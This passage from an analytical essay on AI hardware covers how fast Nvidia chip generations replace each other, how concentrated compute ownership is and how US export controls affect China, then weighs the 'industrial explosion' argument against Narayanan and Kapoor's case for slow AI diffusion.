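The H100 went from almost nothing to 95 percent of these sales in five quarters. Rubin started faster, earning nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. A generation of chips stays on sale for a couple of years before the next replaces it. Epoch AI finds that, about four years after its introduction, a generation typically falls below half of all the computing power Nvidia has sold.

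Older chips often move to less demanding work or poorer users. In the large computer clusters tracked by Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), H100-generation chips outnumber A100s 11 to 1. Yet research papers still mention the A100 more often than the H100 or H200.

The H100 replaced the A100 quickly partly because TSMC already had a suitable process for making it and it ran the same CUDA software. TOPCon solar cells had a similar advantage over thin film, since manufacturers could convert their existing production lines. Google's TPUs differ in design from Nvidia's GPUs but also come from TSMC's factories, so Google mainly has to secure enough capacity there.

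A design that needs its own factories faces a harder problem. Suppose the maker of an optical or neuromorphic chip spends three years building a factory large enough to match the AI chip industry's present output. If the industry keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, its output will be almost 16 times as large by then, and the new factory will supply only about 6 percent of new computing power. Part of the industry's growth comes from better chips, and the new design might also improve over those three years. But its maker would still have to build many more factories just to keep its share, and persuade customers to rewrite their software.

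Rapid growth does help such a challenger in one way. Old chips soon make up a small part of the total, so the challenger only has to win new orders.

### Ownership and export controls

The five cloud companies spending so heavily increased their share of the world's AI computing power from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, while the share held by universities and governments fell.

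Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while total computing power takes almost nine months to double.

Companies can rent chips instead of buying them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for most of theirs. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second. The five AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so plenty was left for other companies.

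That may not last. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI computing and quadruple their amount every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. GPU rental prices already rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which hurts small customers most.

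Computing power is even more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent.

American export controls account for part of China's small share. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. It added restrictions on HBM in December 2024, and in April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to comply with the earlier rules. It loosened the controls later that year, and in December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the United States. The United States and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines, which makes it harder for Huawei to replace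 the chips China cannot import.

Nvidia had gained little business from the looser rules by late 2026. Its November forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). This is probably partly because the Chinese government presses companies to buy Chinese chips, so the forecast does not measure how strictly the United States is limiting sales.

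Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to the newsletter *Weekly* (2026). That is almost a fivefold rise in two years. The world total grew about 3.3-fold a year, or almost elevenfold over the same period. The Chinese figures exclude smuggled chips, which may have added between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Even with the middle estimate of 660,000 included, China's total grew less than eightfold.

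Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allowed this in early 2026, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. The controls therefore affect where the hardware is located more than who can use it.

Export controls have affected China's share of AI hardware more than the world total. While a component is scarce, keeping it from one country mostly moves the finished chips to another. Chinese companies bought a large part of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024, including about $1.4 billion worth from Samsung in December alone. When new controls stopped these sales, American chip designers bought the memory instead.

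### The case for much faster growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that advanced AI could speed up all physical production. Their scenario starts when AI can already do most intellectual work. At first, AI would guide each human worker through cameras and headphones and plan whole factories. They estimate that this guidance could double what the average worker produces, that better management could triple what a firm produces, and that people who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. These effects multiply, so together they would increase output about tenfold within a few years.

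Ford's chassis line cut the labour needed to an eighth within about a year, which supports the idea that better organisation can transform manual work. People who lost office jobs would resemble the wartime workers who moved into aircraft plants.

Ford's assembly line saved only about three dollars a car, and the cost of Calship's Liberty ships fell much less than the labour needed to build them, because the yard still had to buy steel and engines. Directing workers better would not produce more steel, memory chips or electricity unless it worked equally well in those industries. Some of the tenfold gain may also be counted twice, since the best firms are productive partly because they have the best workers.

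In the next stage, robots would replace manual workers and build more robots and factories. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so they could in theory reproduce these in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management would shorten this to about one year. They reach a similar figure from the cost of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. A robot that worked day and night as well as a very good worker could earn that in five months, but building new factories for the robots would slow the process.

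Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because robots become cheaper as factories make more of them. They estimate that across the whole economy, costs halve with every three doublings of output, a learning rate of about 21 percent. Once robots cost half as much, the same effort makes twice as many. If the first three doublings took a year each and the next three took six months each, output would be eight times as high after three years and 64 times as high after four and a half. They think output could eventually double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies and rats can.

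Wartime data on 523 military products suggest slower learning. Unit cost fell by only 4 to 7 percent with each doubling of output, so it would take about 10 to 17 doublings for costs to halve. Even so, ten doublings at one a year would multiply output a thousandfold. The argument therefore depends less on the learning rate than on whether factories could reproduce themselves in about a year at the start.

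That seems doubtful for AI hardware. An advanced chip factory takes two to three years to build, and it needs EUV machines from a company that sold only 44 of them in 2024. If every part of the supply chain took three years to double its output, chip output would grow by 26 percent a year. AI chip output grows much faster than that today partly because it takes logic chips and memory from other products, as wartime manufacturers took workers and buildings from the car industry. That source of growth runs out once AI companies use most of the supply. Davidson and Hadshar can reply that AI would also speed up construction and toolmaking, and that a few ambitious factories have opened within a year, but no one has built a leading chip factory that fast.

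Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research. But it treats the comparison with fruit flies as weak evidence and objects that hardly anyone has worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build. The one public exception it names is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system, which abundant robot labour could double within weeks. If Binder is right, power might expand faster than chip factories. Nobody has published a similar estimate for an EUV machine, which has far more parts and much finer tolerances.

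### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and getting people and organisations to adopt them. The speed of adoption depends on how fast people can learn new habits, companies can reorganise and governments can change the rules. Better AI does little to speed up these changes, especially in areas such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous.

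Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Early factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about forty years later, when owners had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged their factories around the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

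Several earlier technologies spread slowly even after they were available. The electric car lost its early market partly because most homes had no good electricity supply. Opel introduced assembly lines in Germany eleven years after Ford, although Ford had not kept them secret, and British car ownership fell further behind America's in the 1920s. Car makers kept using vacuum tubes in radios long after transistors became available.

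But these examples mostly concern many separate people and firms using a technology, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by diffusion. A cloud company can buy a million chips without persuading hospitals to change how they work. A few large buyers decided to increase AI hardware severalfold in two years, and they didn't need wide agreement to do it. The Maritime Commission could order thousands of Liberty ships in much the same way.

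The two kinds of diffusion cannot stay separate for long, because customers have to pay for the hardware eventually. If companies spend $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years, they will eventually write off $1 trillion a year, and AI would have to bring in more than that for them to profit. Some AI revenue comes from advertising, since AI chooses the posts and advertisements that people see on services such as Instagram.

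Sales of language models are growing fast enough to challenge the view that AI adoption will be slow. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the start of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. But $45 billion is less than a twentieth of $1 trillion, and most other AI companies sell far less. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, investors will probably stop funding the growth in AI hardware before shortages of power or chip factories stop it.

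A fall in investment would slow the production of new chips but could help existing ones spread. When solar manufacturers built too many factories around 2011, panel prices fell and many of the manufacturers went bankrupt. Owners of half-empty data centres would likewise have to cut their prices, and universities and small companies could then rent chips they cannot afford in 2026.
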